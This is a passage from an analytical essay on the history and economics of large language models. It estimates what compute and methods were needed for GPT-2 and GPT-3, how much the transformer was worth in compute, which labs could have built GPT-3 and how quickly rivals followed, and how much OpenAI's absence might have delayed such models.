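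BlueGene/L was expensive, but it cost less than the $290 million dynomight gives. That sum paid for two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Purple, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002). Even if BlueGene/L had cost the whole amount, spreading it over four years gives about $200,000 a day, or $11 million for 56 days, which is close to Cottier's first estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run. But that covers only one successful run. As a rule of thumb, a team learning from scratch spends ten times as much on preliminary work, so it would have needed the world's best computer for another year and a half.

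A team that already knew what to build could have trained the larger of the original transformers on 2005 hardware in about 31 hours. At the same speed, GPT-3's final training run would have taken 48 years.

### Why nobody tried

The obvious reasons nobody did this are that the necessary methods did not exist in 2005 and that Livermore's job was nuclear weapons. dynomight accepts both but thinks they leave open why nobody had invented the methods and why nobody was building supercomputers for language.

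In one thought experiment, civilisation collapses, and after a thousand years people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except that 10²¹ operations are enough to train a useful statistical model on huge amounts of text. dynomight thinks that from that point they would build one sooner than we did, even without knowing about the transformer architecture.

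In 2000, researchers did not know how to make language models much better, what a good one would cost, how long it would take to build or how useful it would be. A sponsor will pay at most what they think success is worth multiplied by how likely they think it is, and few people in 2005 would have thought success likely enough to justify tens of millions of dollars.

On this account, cheaper computing affected the date mainly by letting people afford more experiments, and the cost of the final training run was secondary. The first test of attention, for example, cost so little that three researchers could run it without first convincing anyone that they would transform the field. Good results then raised other people's estimates of p. In dynomight's view, the uncertainty began to fall around 2018, and the scaling laws later allowed developers to plan ahead.

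This seems a better explanation than either of the simplified pictures, though it is based more on a plausible story than on measurements. Some evidence also supports the compute-constrained picture. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern points to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose extrapolations of the price of computing, made decades earlier, implied insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. Gwern thought these forecasts were holding up. Moravec got the decade about right without knowing any of the later ideas, which is hard to explain if ideas were all that mattered. But we can't use a forecast that is good to within a decade to determine whether GPT-3 had to come in 2020 or could have come in 2025.

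### Separating better methods from more computing

A newer model usually beats an older one both because its developer used better methods and because the developer spent more computing on it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two statistically. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the year of publication Y and the loss L on one of three standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation of the form

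L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the "effective" size and data, which grow exponentially with the year of publication even if the real N and D stay the same. For example, N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement.

The constants α and β describe how much a larger model or more data should help by itself. The equation attributes any remaining improvement over the years to methods. If a model from 2019 has the same N and D as one from 2016 but a lower loss, the equation can fit both only if the later model has a larger effective size or more effective data. Since training compute is about 6ND, the growth rates of effective size and effective data combine into one rate for effective compute.

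The computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. At that rate, better methods were worth about 22,000 times as much computing over 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues say the computing that developers actually used grew about a million times over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale computing accounts for a little under two-thirds of the total. The million is a rough figure. In their source, computing doubles every six months, which gives a million in ten years but only about 260,000 in nine, and their own chart shows 17 million. Computing contributed more than methods under all three figures.

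Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one particular model to another. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it lowers the loss across every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, scale explains 60 to 95 percent of the gains and methods explain 5 to 40 percent. The share due to methods falls over time. Better use of data accounts for 44 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only 7 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. These shares come from point estimates, which they offer only as illustrations.

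The estimates also can't easily separate the effects of better methods from those of larger budgets, because developers tended to adopt both at the same time. The data don't directly show a 10,000-fold gain, let alone a 22,000-fold one. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the link between scale and measured efficiency might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Scale could have produced most of the progress without the price of computing deciding the date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, at a factor of 32. Millionfold growth in training compute over ten years leaves a factor of about 30,000 for everything else, such as specialised chips, more chips and longer training runs. Much of that came from people deciding to spend more. If computing had been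 the only constraint, those decisions would have followed automatically from falling prices, but budgets plainly grew far faster than prices fell.

### How much computing was the transformer worth?

To estimate this, Ho and colleagues added a term to their equation that lowers the loss of every transformer by a fixed percentage, with a best fit of 5.4 percent. They then calculated how much computing another network would need to make up the difference. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, it would need 9.6 times as much, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. For one trained with 10²² operations, it would need 8.4 times as much.

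Ho and colleagues describe the transformer's 9.6-fold gain as nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods. Since log(9.6) / log(20,000) ≈ 0.23, the transformer accounts for 23 percent of nine years' progress, or just over two years. "Nearly two years" was correct for their March 2024 preprint, where the gain was 7.2 times, and the published version kept the wording. The interval of 4.3 to 34.5 corresponds to between 16 months and a little over three years.

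Both versions of the paper also mention an earlier, much larger figure. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computing power. That comparison is direct, but it covers only one translation task and includes three years of other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain, apparently meaning this one.

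Averaging over published models gives only a rough estimate of a design's value, because researchers tune their own models carefully, use different texts and report different details. The fixed percentage is also an assumption, and it makes the transformer's advantage almost the same for small and large models. Experiments that train transformers alongside other networks suggest that the advantage changes with size.

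### Older networks at larger scale

The main alternative in 2017 was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next. Learned "gates" control how much of that memory it keeps and how much new information it adds.

This memory works less well over long distances. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested trained LSTMs by removing all but the most recent tokens before the word they had to predict. Their predictions barely got worse as long as about 200 tokens remained, so on average they made little use of anything earlier. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters and found that they predicted tokens near the start of a text equally well, but that transformers predicted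 later tokens better. A weakness like this would have hurt GPT-3 in particular, because few-shot learning depends on examples that may be hundreds of tokens back.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap changes with scale. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, the loss fell approximately as

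transformer: C^(−0.093)

LSTM: C^(−0.067)

The transformer's curve is steeper, so the LSTM falls further behind as both get bigger. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs a multiple of C that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. The multiple grows about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the multiple was 8 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77 for typical models of 2017. Extending the curves to 2023, they get 352 for the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer.

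A team using BlueGene/L in 2005 would have had LSTMs but no transformers, so matching GPT-2 would have taken much longer than 41 days. Extending the same curves to GPT-2's 10²¹ operations suggests that LSTMs would need several hundred times as much computation, which would take several decades. With the multiple of about 8 from Ho and colleagues, it would take 11 months. The estimate of several decades is a very long extrapolation, because none of the networks in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters. But even 11 months would have made GPT-2 by far the largest project on the machine, for a result nobody expected. The survivors in dynomight's thought experiment would also have to find something like the transformer before they could train GPT-2 in 41 days.

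The figure of 352 is debatable. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of the total gain from all methods by 2023, normally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also admit that better settings might help the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, too short to fully show the LSTM's trouble with distant text, so the gap may be larger in ordinary use. It seems fairly certain that the gap grows with scale, since the growth is already visible within the range they measured, but its size at GPT-3's scale is very uncertain.

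If a new design has only a small advantage in small models, researchers with little computing power may test it and see nothing remarkable. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can even be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Some ideas therefore had to wait for enough computing power to show their advantage, though the transformer needed only eight GPUs.

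### Would something else have filled the gap?

Without the transformer, researchers could still have moved beyond the LSTM of 1997. Attention had been public since 2014, and someone else could have removed the recurrence from models that used it. Researchers have also since found good alternatives in Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, and xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM from a group in Austria that includes Hochreiter. Both avoid comparing every token with every other, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

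In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared xLSTM with transformers of the type Meta used for Llama 2, its open-weight model of 2023. They trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, using about as much computing in total as GPT-3's final run. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute, across almost five orders of magnitude. This is partly because xLSTM needs less computation to combine information from different tokens, so the same amount of compute can train a larger network. The advantage may be smaller against other transformers. It may also be smaller on shorter texts, because most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, which are long enough for the computation used by attention to matter. xLSTM's own developers made the comparison, and no one has yet independently confirmed it on this scale.

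If the result holds, large language models could have been built with recurrent networks instead of attention. But xLSTM is weak evidence about what people would have built in 2019. Beck and colleagues drew on several years of experience with transformers. Their network alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of simple layers that transformers use, and unlike the old LSTM it can process all the tokens of a training text at once. They also had the optimisation methods, filtered web text and scaling laws of the 2020s, and they knew that a large language model was worth the effort. The transformer's success had also led more people to look for an alternative to it.

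If nobody had found a replacement, developers could have spent more on computing instead. The computing used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to a trend that Gundlach and colleagues cite, so a developer could make up a handicap of F in ln(F) / ln(4.1) years. The last column of the table shows how long this would take if budgets stayed the same and other methods improved at the rate Ho and colleagues found, which halves the computing needed every 7.5 months.

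| Estimate of the transformer's advantage | Factor in computing | Years of budget growth | Years of other progress in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, average of published models | 9.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | 61 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute levels of 2017 | 77 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2023 | 352 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

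If budgets had kept growing and methods had kept improving, the waits would have been shorter, at under a year for the factor of 9.6. That estimate is probably too short, because budgets grew in response to good results and would have grown more slowly with weaker ones. The last column also assumes that methods would have improved just as fast without the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the other changes they tested were together worth less than a factor of ten. A substitute design would have shortened the delay. One to four years is a reasonable range for the delay if Google's researchers had never published the transformer, but nobody has measured how quickly a substitute would have appeared, and that could matter more than everything in the table.

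### Where a delay could have acted

An input has slack if there is more of it than the next step requires. Removing a little of that input delays nothing, so delaying large language models would have required restricting whichever input was scarce at the time. The scarce input changed between 2012 and 2020.

Titan, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2012, was already powerful enough to train large language models. It ran Linpack at 17.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at that speed it could have trained GPT-2 in 16 hours and GPT-3 in about seven months. But language researchers had only a few GPUs each. They had none of the necessary designs and could run few of the small experiments that produced such ideas. Restricting supercomputers would therefore have achieved nothing. Making GPUs scarce for everyone might have slowed the research, but millions of people bought them for video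 games, and nobody had a reason to restrict them. Withholding ideas would have required somebody to know which of hundreds of research projects mattered.

By the end of 2017 the transformer was public and computing power was plentiful. DeepMind had just trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Gwern points out that GPT-3 used about twice as much computing as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind would therefore have used around 150 times GPT-2's training compute on Go, more than a year before GPT-2 appeared. A company with that much computing power could have trained a model at about half the scale of GPT-3 in 2018, if it had seen a reason to. But nobody had yet shown that pretraining a transformer on raw text worked, let alone that it kept working at a hundred times the size. The last good opportunity to hold back the method had been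 a few months earlier, when the eight people who developed the transformer and their employer could have kept it to themselves. After publication, large language models could only have been delayed if the evidence for pretraining had arrived more slowly, and in 2018 several groups were producing that evidence at once.

OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 without pushing its design, training data, spending or use of computing to the limit. Gwern called the design a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018" and noted that the training text would fit on a laptop and that the model was cheap by the standards of a government or a large company. OpenAI could also have used its computing better. DeepMind's researchers showed in 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more text than the scaling laws of 2020 recommended, and Ho and colleagues calculate that this cuts the computing needed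 by a factor of two to four at the largest scales. A rival that knew this in 2020 could have matched GPT-3 for less money.

Few people were confident that scaling would keep paying off, however. Even Gwern, an unusually strong enthusiast for scale, had suspected from other large models that the gains were already tailing off and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Many researchers thought the approach crude and wasteful. Even after GPT-3, Gwern doubted that many organisations would change course, but this underestimated how persuasive a working chatbot would be. Very few people had to approve GPT-3, and if they had refused, the computing power, text and published methods would still have been there for the next group willing to make the same bet.

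## Who else could have built them, and how soon?

Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind could probably have built a model at GPT-3's level by 2020. They had the chips and the people, but neither was as convinced as OpenAI that a much larger language model would be worth the cost. Most other developers also lacked computing power or experience. After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind took about seven months to train a better model, and Google took about a year and a half. Meta took almost two years to release a copy.

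### Google

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared AI companies by their publications, their largest training runs and the methods they invented. Google's laboratories, not counting DeepMind, had the largest training runs for much of the 2010s. The ten largest documented language models of mid-2023 used methods from Google about three times as often as methods from OpenAI.

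Google had also used a lot of computing power to train language systems before GPT-3. Its 2016 translation system took about 7 × 10²¹ operations to train, more than the highest estimate for GPT-2. In January 2020 it presented Meena, a chatbot that had only 2.6 billion parameters but took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, a third as many as GPT-3. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why Google came later.

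Gwern thought in 2020 that the explanation was a lack of belief. He thought Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, was too practical and short-term to spend so much on something so speculative. It did build some very large networks that use only part of their parameters for each token, but he thought this was mostly because it expected to use them in Google Translate. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models such as BERT, told Cottier something similar for his 2022 study of how GPT-3-like models spread. She said laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but she was unsure whether such a model would have been a priority.

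David Luan was roughly the 30th person OpenAI hired and later led Google's work on large language models. According to Summify's summary of his podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he blamed Google's slowness on its internal system for allocating resources, known as the Brain Credit Marketplace. If he is right, Google had enough computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but no single team could easily get it.

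Google's co-founder Sergey Brin discussed the period in a conversation at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that he said Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper, and that it was also afraid to release chatbots that "say dumb things". Luan and Brin both spoke after OpenAI's success had made Google's caution look like a mistake, but their accounts agree with what Gwern wrote in 2020, when that was far less obvious.

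### DeepMind

DeepMind had used about half of GPT-3's training compute on a Go program in 2017, and its researchers were among the most cited in the industry. Gwern attributed to it a "weak scaling hypothesis", the view that general intelligence requires many separate algorithms, which researchers have to discover one at a time and can then scale up. A laboratory that believes this will spend heavily on a method that has already solved a hard problem, as DeepMind did with Go, but has no particular reason to invest in predicting text. Gwern expected DeepMind to continue with this approach for another decade or two. He argued that OpenAI had less to lose because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

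He was partly wrong about DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he joined, because it wanted them for safety research. GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", he said. In late October 2020, Gwern noted that nobody, apart from GPT-3's developers and those building models that use only some of their parameters at a time, had yet published a model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Less than two months later, DeepMind finished training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but it did not publish the result for another year.

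Outsiders who see only what a rival publishes can easily underestimate its interest. But DeepMind's early start was not fully independent of OpenAI, since it began after someone from OpenAI joined DeepMind.

### Microsoft

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange of 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, discussed how far the company had fallen behind (Nadella and Scott, 2019). A heavily redacted version became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*).

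Scott wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to produce game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure for language and Microsoft could not easily copy the results. Microsoft took about six months to train BERT-large, which had 340 million parameters, even though Google had published the design. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Scott thought Microsoft had very good researchers, but that its core deep learning teams were small and would take time to learn to work at scale even with more money. He put Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

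Scott's email is unusually good evidence because he was writing privately about a project his company had just struggled with. But he was apparently also arguing for a large investment. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer. Scott's estimate of the gap proved too pessimistic, at least on model size. Eight months later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which was 50 times the size of BERT-large.

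Microsoft, which paid for OpenAI's computing, invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Nadella later recalled that Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, had told him he was going to "burn this billion dollars" (Andrews 2026, *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*). Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent the billion on its own researchers, or it might have agreed with Gates and not spent it.

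Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia later trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, and announced it in October 2021. Cottier doubted that the two companies would have trained such a large model if GPT-3 had been a disappointment.

### Meta

Meta had capable researchers. They had built RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, and a 2023 comparison by Cottier and colleagues ranks Meta behind only Google and OpenAI as a source of methods for the largest language models. But Meta consistently trailed the frontier in computing power. The gap was narrowest in May 2022, when Meta's largest training run was still only about a sixth the size of the industry's largest. Gwern dismissed Meta's laboratory as uninterested in scaling.

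The schedule of OPT-175B, Meta's $6 million copy of GPT-3, suggests that he was right about 2020. The project took 78 days, and Meta published the result in May 2022, about four months after training ended. Work on it therefore began around October 2021, some 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so most of Meta's delay came before the project started. By waiting, Meta also got the newer chips and free software that made its copy cheaper.

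### Chinese groups, Naver and AI21 Labs

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu published an early study of scaling in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's scaling laws. Baidu did not build a model like GPT-3 until after OpenAI had. Gwern called Chinese companies a "question mark". He saw some interest in general AI there and less hostility to it than in the West, but thought that easy money for surveillance and online shopping drew effort away from everything else.

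Cottier and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese companies other than SenseTime, which specialised in computer vision, received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. This may reflect a gap in talent. But much Chinese research never appears in the academic venues they counted, so citation counts may understate these companies' strength.

Chinese developers certainly had enough computing by 2021. That spring, Huawei and its partners, including the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory, announced PanGu-alpha, a model with more than 200 billion parameters. They trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, and Cottier was 90 percent confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. In October, the server maker Inspur announced Yuan 1.0, which took slightly more computing to train than GPT-3. Baidu followed in December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and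 Peng Cheng Laboratory provided some of the computing.

Two companies outside China that Gwern didn't mention were ahead of Inspur and Baidu. Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, announced a Korean model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. About a month later, AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had raised only $34.5 million, finished a model slightly larger than GPT-3. Training it must have used a large part of the company's money. A small startup took this risk in 2021, which suggests that more organisations were always able to build such a model than wanted to.

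### EleutherAI, universities and governments

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, was founded to replicate GPT-3, one of its leading contributors told Cottier, but it had very little computing power. It began with free access to Google's chips, which was not enough. The cloud company CoreWeave then lent it chips for free to test CoreWeave's equipment. Two people did most of the work on EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which it announced in February 2022. The model used between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's training compute, depending on the estimate, and performed worse.

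Universities had people who understood the methods, but they normally couldn't pay for a training run of this size. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing were able to train GLM-130B, which may well have been better than GPT-3, because the startup Zhipu.AI provided the 768 chips.

Governments owned some of the largest computers in the world but had few people who could train a large neural network. Gwern joked that the US military would not let its developers use the standard free software for training one. Governments therefore tended to sponsor other people's projects. For example, French research agencies gave about $3.4 million worth of computing to BLOOM, a model developed mainly by the company Hugging Face. An intelligence agency could have trained a model in secret, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

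### How long the followers took

Cottier searched for every model of roughly GPT-3's kind and scale that developers had made public by September 2022. He found 13, including GPT-3. He was 85 percent confident that no university, independent group, very small company or government laboratory had replicated GPT-3 on its own.

The table gives one model for each of the main followers. Some developers finished a model long before they announced it, so the table uses Cottier's estimate of the completion date where there is one.

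| Developer | Model | Date | Months after GPT-3's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Gopher | finished December 2020 | 7 |
| Naver | HyperClova | announced May 2021 | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | finished about June 2021 | 12 |
| Inspur | Yuan 1.0 | announced October 2021 | 16 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | announced October 2021 | 16 |
| Google | PaLM | finished about late 2021 | 18 |
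| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | announced December 2021 | 19 |
| Meta | OPT-175B | announced May 2022 | 23 |
| Tsinghua and Zhipu.AI | GLM-130B | announced August 2022 | 26 |

Some of these models may not have matched GPT-3. Cottier gave HyperClova only even odds of having done so, because estimates of its training compute differ by more than a factor of ten. He originally counted OPT-175B as a successful replication, since it came within about 2 percentage points of GPT-3 on the tests used for both. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall. So it is doubtful that anyone who set out to copy GPT-3 had fully succeeded by the end of 2022. The developers who surpassed GPT-3 had mostly been building models of their own.

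The starting date is also somewhat arbitrary. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that GPT-3 had existed for months before the company published the paper. DeepMind's lag would be longer than seven months if it were measured from when each model first worked.

### Why a follower lag is not the length of a delay

Before finishing its own model, every developer in the table knew that GPT-3 had worked. The Gopher team wrote that OpenAI's work had inspired them. The lags therefore probably understate how long a rival would have taken without GPT-3's example. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the efforts of both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

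But other developers had started building larger models before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Nvidia published a model with 8 billion parameters in September 2019. Google followed in October with T5, which had 11 billion, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, in February 2020. The size of the largest model had doubled in about five months. If that pace had continued, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around the middle of 2021.

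There are two reasons not to rely on this extrapolation. First, each new model needed a sponsor who thought the last one had justified its cost, and not everyone found the results striking enough to continue. Second, OpenAI partly caused the trend. Nvidia, for example, based its model closely on GPT-2. The models of 2019 and early 2020 are therefore good evidence that others would have continued if OpenAI had abandoned GPT-3, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had built neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3.

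A lag can also overstate how long a developer would have taken without the leader. A developer that can no longer be first has less reason to hurry, and it may be able to rent the leader's model instead of building one. Meta spent most of its 23-month lag on something else. If nobody had built GPT-3, other developers could still have gained the advantage of being first, though few people would have known that it was worth having.

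### Is it enough to know that something works?

Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener estimated that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer "is already some 50% of his way toward that answer". He thought that once the world knew the bomb was possible, capable scientists anywhere could repeat the work within a few years. By the same reasoning, OpenAI helped its rivals more by showing that GPT-3 worked than by describing how it had built the model.

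The public reaction to GPT-3 fits this claim. The paper gave a full list of model sizes and settings, but it attracted surprisingly little attention when OpenAI published it in May 2020. Interest surged that summer, when OpenAI let selected people try the model and they began posting the results on Twitter. These posts contained almost no technical information.

Google's case supports the same conclusion. It had invented the design and owned the chips, so its engineers must have been able to do everything in the GPT-3 paper. But it lacked a reason to make such a model a priority until GPT-3 provided one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account of an earlier stage of the field. He said that the ideas existed, and that once the data and computing did too, the missing piece was the "conviction" that combining them would work. Cottier concluded that the attention a result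 receives matters as much for its spread as whether the developer publishes it.

Andrews, who runs a software company, goes further and argues that rivals did not need a demonstration, because the published papers were enough to act on and the people who moved early simply took them seriously. But this is much easier to say afterwards, since researchers in 2019 had many promising results to choose from and most led nowhere. Scott had access to the same papers as everyone else, but he says he changed his mind because of Microsoft's trouble in copying Google.

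Technical details mattered more to developers with fewer resources. EleutherAI was convinced from the start but still needed chips. Microsoft had a demonstration of BERT and its published design, but still needed six months to train it. OpenAI did not release the software that spread GPT-3 over thousands of chips, so Nvidia's researchers had to work out their own method. They published it in April 2021, and AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and the BLOOM team all used Nvidia's code.

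DeepMind's March 2022 finding about training smaller models on more text did even more to lower the barrier. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, which would take about a third of GPT-3's training compute. EleutherAI had already trained a model with more than 15 billion parameters, and by November 2022 Cottier thought the group could match GPT-3 if it collected enough text.

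So Wiener's claim seems to hold for Google and DeepMind, which already had everything they needed except a strong enough reason. The proof mostly made everyone else want to build such a model, and how soon they could do so depended on chips and technical knowledge. The atomic bomb is an imperfect precedent, because although the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, only four years after the United States, its spies had supplied much of the design.

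### What happens when one developer drops out?

A simple model shows how much the number of rivals matters. Suppose that n developers work independently, and that each has the same chance of success at any moment, amounting to r successes a year. One developer alone would wait 1/r years on average. All n together wait 1/(rn) years for the first success. If one of them drops out, the wait becomes 1/(r(n − 1)), so the average delay is

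1/(r(n − 1)) − 1/(rn) = 1/(r·n·(n − 1)) years.

The table uses r = 0.2, which means each developer would take five years on its own. This value is an illustration and does not come from data.

| Number of developers | Average delay if one drops out | Average delay if the one that drops out would have been first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 3 months | 15 months |
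| 10 | 3 weeks | 7 months |

The middle column applies to somebody looking ahead, say in 2018, who did not know which developer would win. With ten developers, there is a 90 percent chance that the one that drops out would have lost anyway, in which case its absence changes nothing. But OpenAI did come first, so the delay from removing it is the whole time that the others would still have needed, 1/(r(n − 1)), which is n times the figure in the middle column. People who argue that one developer among ten hardly matters are usually relying on the three-week figure, even when they are talking about the developer that won.

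The developers of 2020 were also far from equal. If their rates add up to R, removing a developer with rate r₁ causes an average delay of 1/(R − r₁) − 1/R. Suppose there is one eager developer with a rate of 0.5 and four reluctant ones with rates of 0.05 each. Removing the eager developer delays the first success by 3.6 years on average, while removing a reluctant one delays it by 40 days. The number of organisations that could afford a GPT-3 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing OpenAI, because most of them were not trying to build one.

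The model leaves out several things that would have shortened the delay. Real rates rise over time because chips get cheaper and methods improve, and this shortens the longest waits most. People who leave one developer can also join another or start their own. Irving took his interest in large language models from OpenAI to DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2023 it had carried out one of the largest training runs in the world. If OpenAI had closed in 2019, its researchers would still have believed in scaling, and some would probably have found another employer with chips.

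Other omitted factors would have made the delay longer. Each developer's results encouraged the others, so removing OpenAI would also have removed GPT-2, which was one of Nvidia's and Microsoft's reasons to build larger models. The developers also shared the same doubts. If most of the field thinks that scaling is crude and wasteful, ten developers with enough chips may all hesitate for that reason, and the first success could take nearly as long as it would with only one developer.

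## How much later would they have come without OpenAI?

If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2, a model at GPT-3's level would probably have arrived one or two years later than it did. If OpenAI had never existed, the delay would have been longer. Published guesses range from a few days to a few decades, mostly because people imagine removing different things (one product launch, or three whole companies) and measure the delay to different end points (a chatbot, or AGI). All these figures are judgements, and several of the people who gave numbers called them wild or vague guesses.

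### Delays to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Suppose OpenAI had announced GPT-2 and then decided not to build anything larger. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, and Cottier thought GPT-3's example had saved it six months (range 1 to 18). On that estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in June 2021 without GPT-3, with a range of January 2021 to June 2022. That is about 13 months after GPT-3's announcement in May 2020, with a range of 8 to 25.

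Extrapolating the growth in model sizes before GPT-3 also pointed to the middle of 2021, though neither method is independent of OpenAI's earlier work.

Software would not have held anyone back for long. Nvidia published the code for its own large model, Megatron, in September 2019. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* cites the researcher Toby Shevlane's view that this made GPT-2-like models very easy to train for anyone with enough GPUs. Training models a hundred times larger was harder, but DeepMind did it without OpenAI's code.

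The commenter under Critch's post was talking about ChatGPT when they guessed 3 to 7 years. They thought a model as impressive as GPT-4 would have followed within three years of anything like ChatGPT. They offered the 3 to 7 years as a rough impression and asked for better-informed estimates.

Taken literally, the guess puts the first chatbot as good as ChatGPT between late 2025 and late 2029. It seems unlikely that Google would have needed until 2029 to build one. Google presented its chatbot Meena before GPT-3 existed, and by early 2022 it had a much larger successor, LaMDA, which it had trained without RLHF. Google might have taken years to offer such a chatbot to the public, so the guess is more plausible as a release date than as the date when one could first have been built.

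Without OpenAI, the people who worked there could still have worked elsewhere. A reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after its founding. But Anthropic's staff included people who had built GPT-3, so they were largely repeating their own work. If they had gone to a new employer in 2019, they would not yet have had that success to show.

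### Christiano and Habryka on the ChatGPT launch

Launching ChatGPT was a separate decision from building the model, and OpenAI could easily have decided against it. Willison (2025) recalled a Forbes report that the company nearly didn't release it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the magazine, “None of us were that enamored by it.”

In early 2023 Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to put a number on the effect of that launch. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and was defending the work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought RLHF had made ChatGPT possible and that ChatGPT had done far more damage than that. The argument went roughly as follows:

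1. Habryka valued the launch at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.
2. Christiano asked how much total investment there was in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, most of it inside large companies.
3. Habryka guessed that this total varies by about 50 percent from year to year, and that successful products explain about half of the variation. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain, so ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of it. He thought this was reasonable for the most successful AI product ever.
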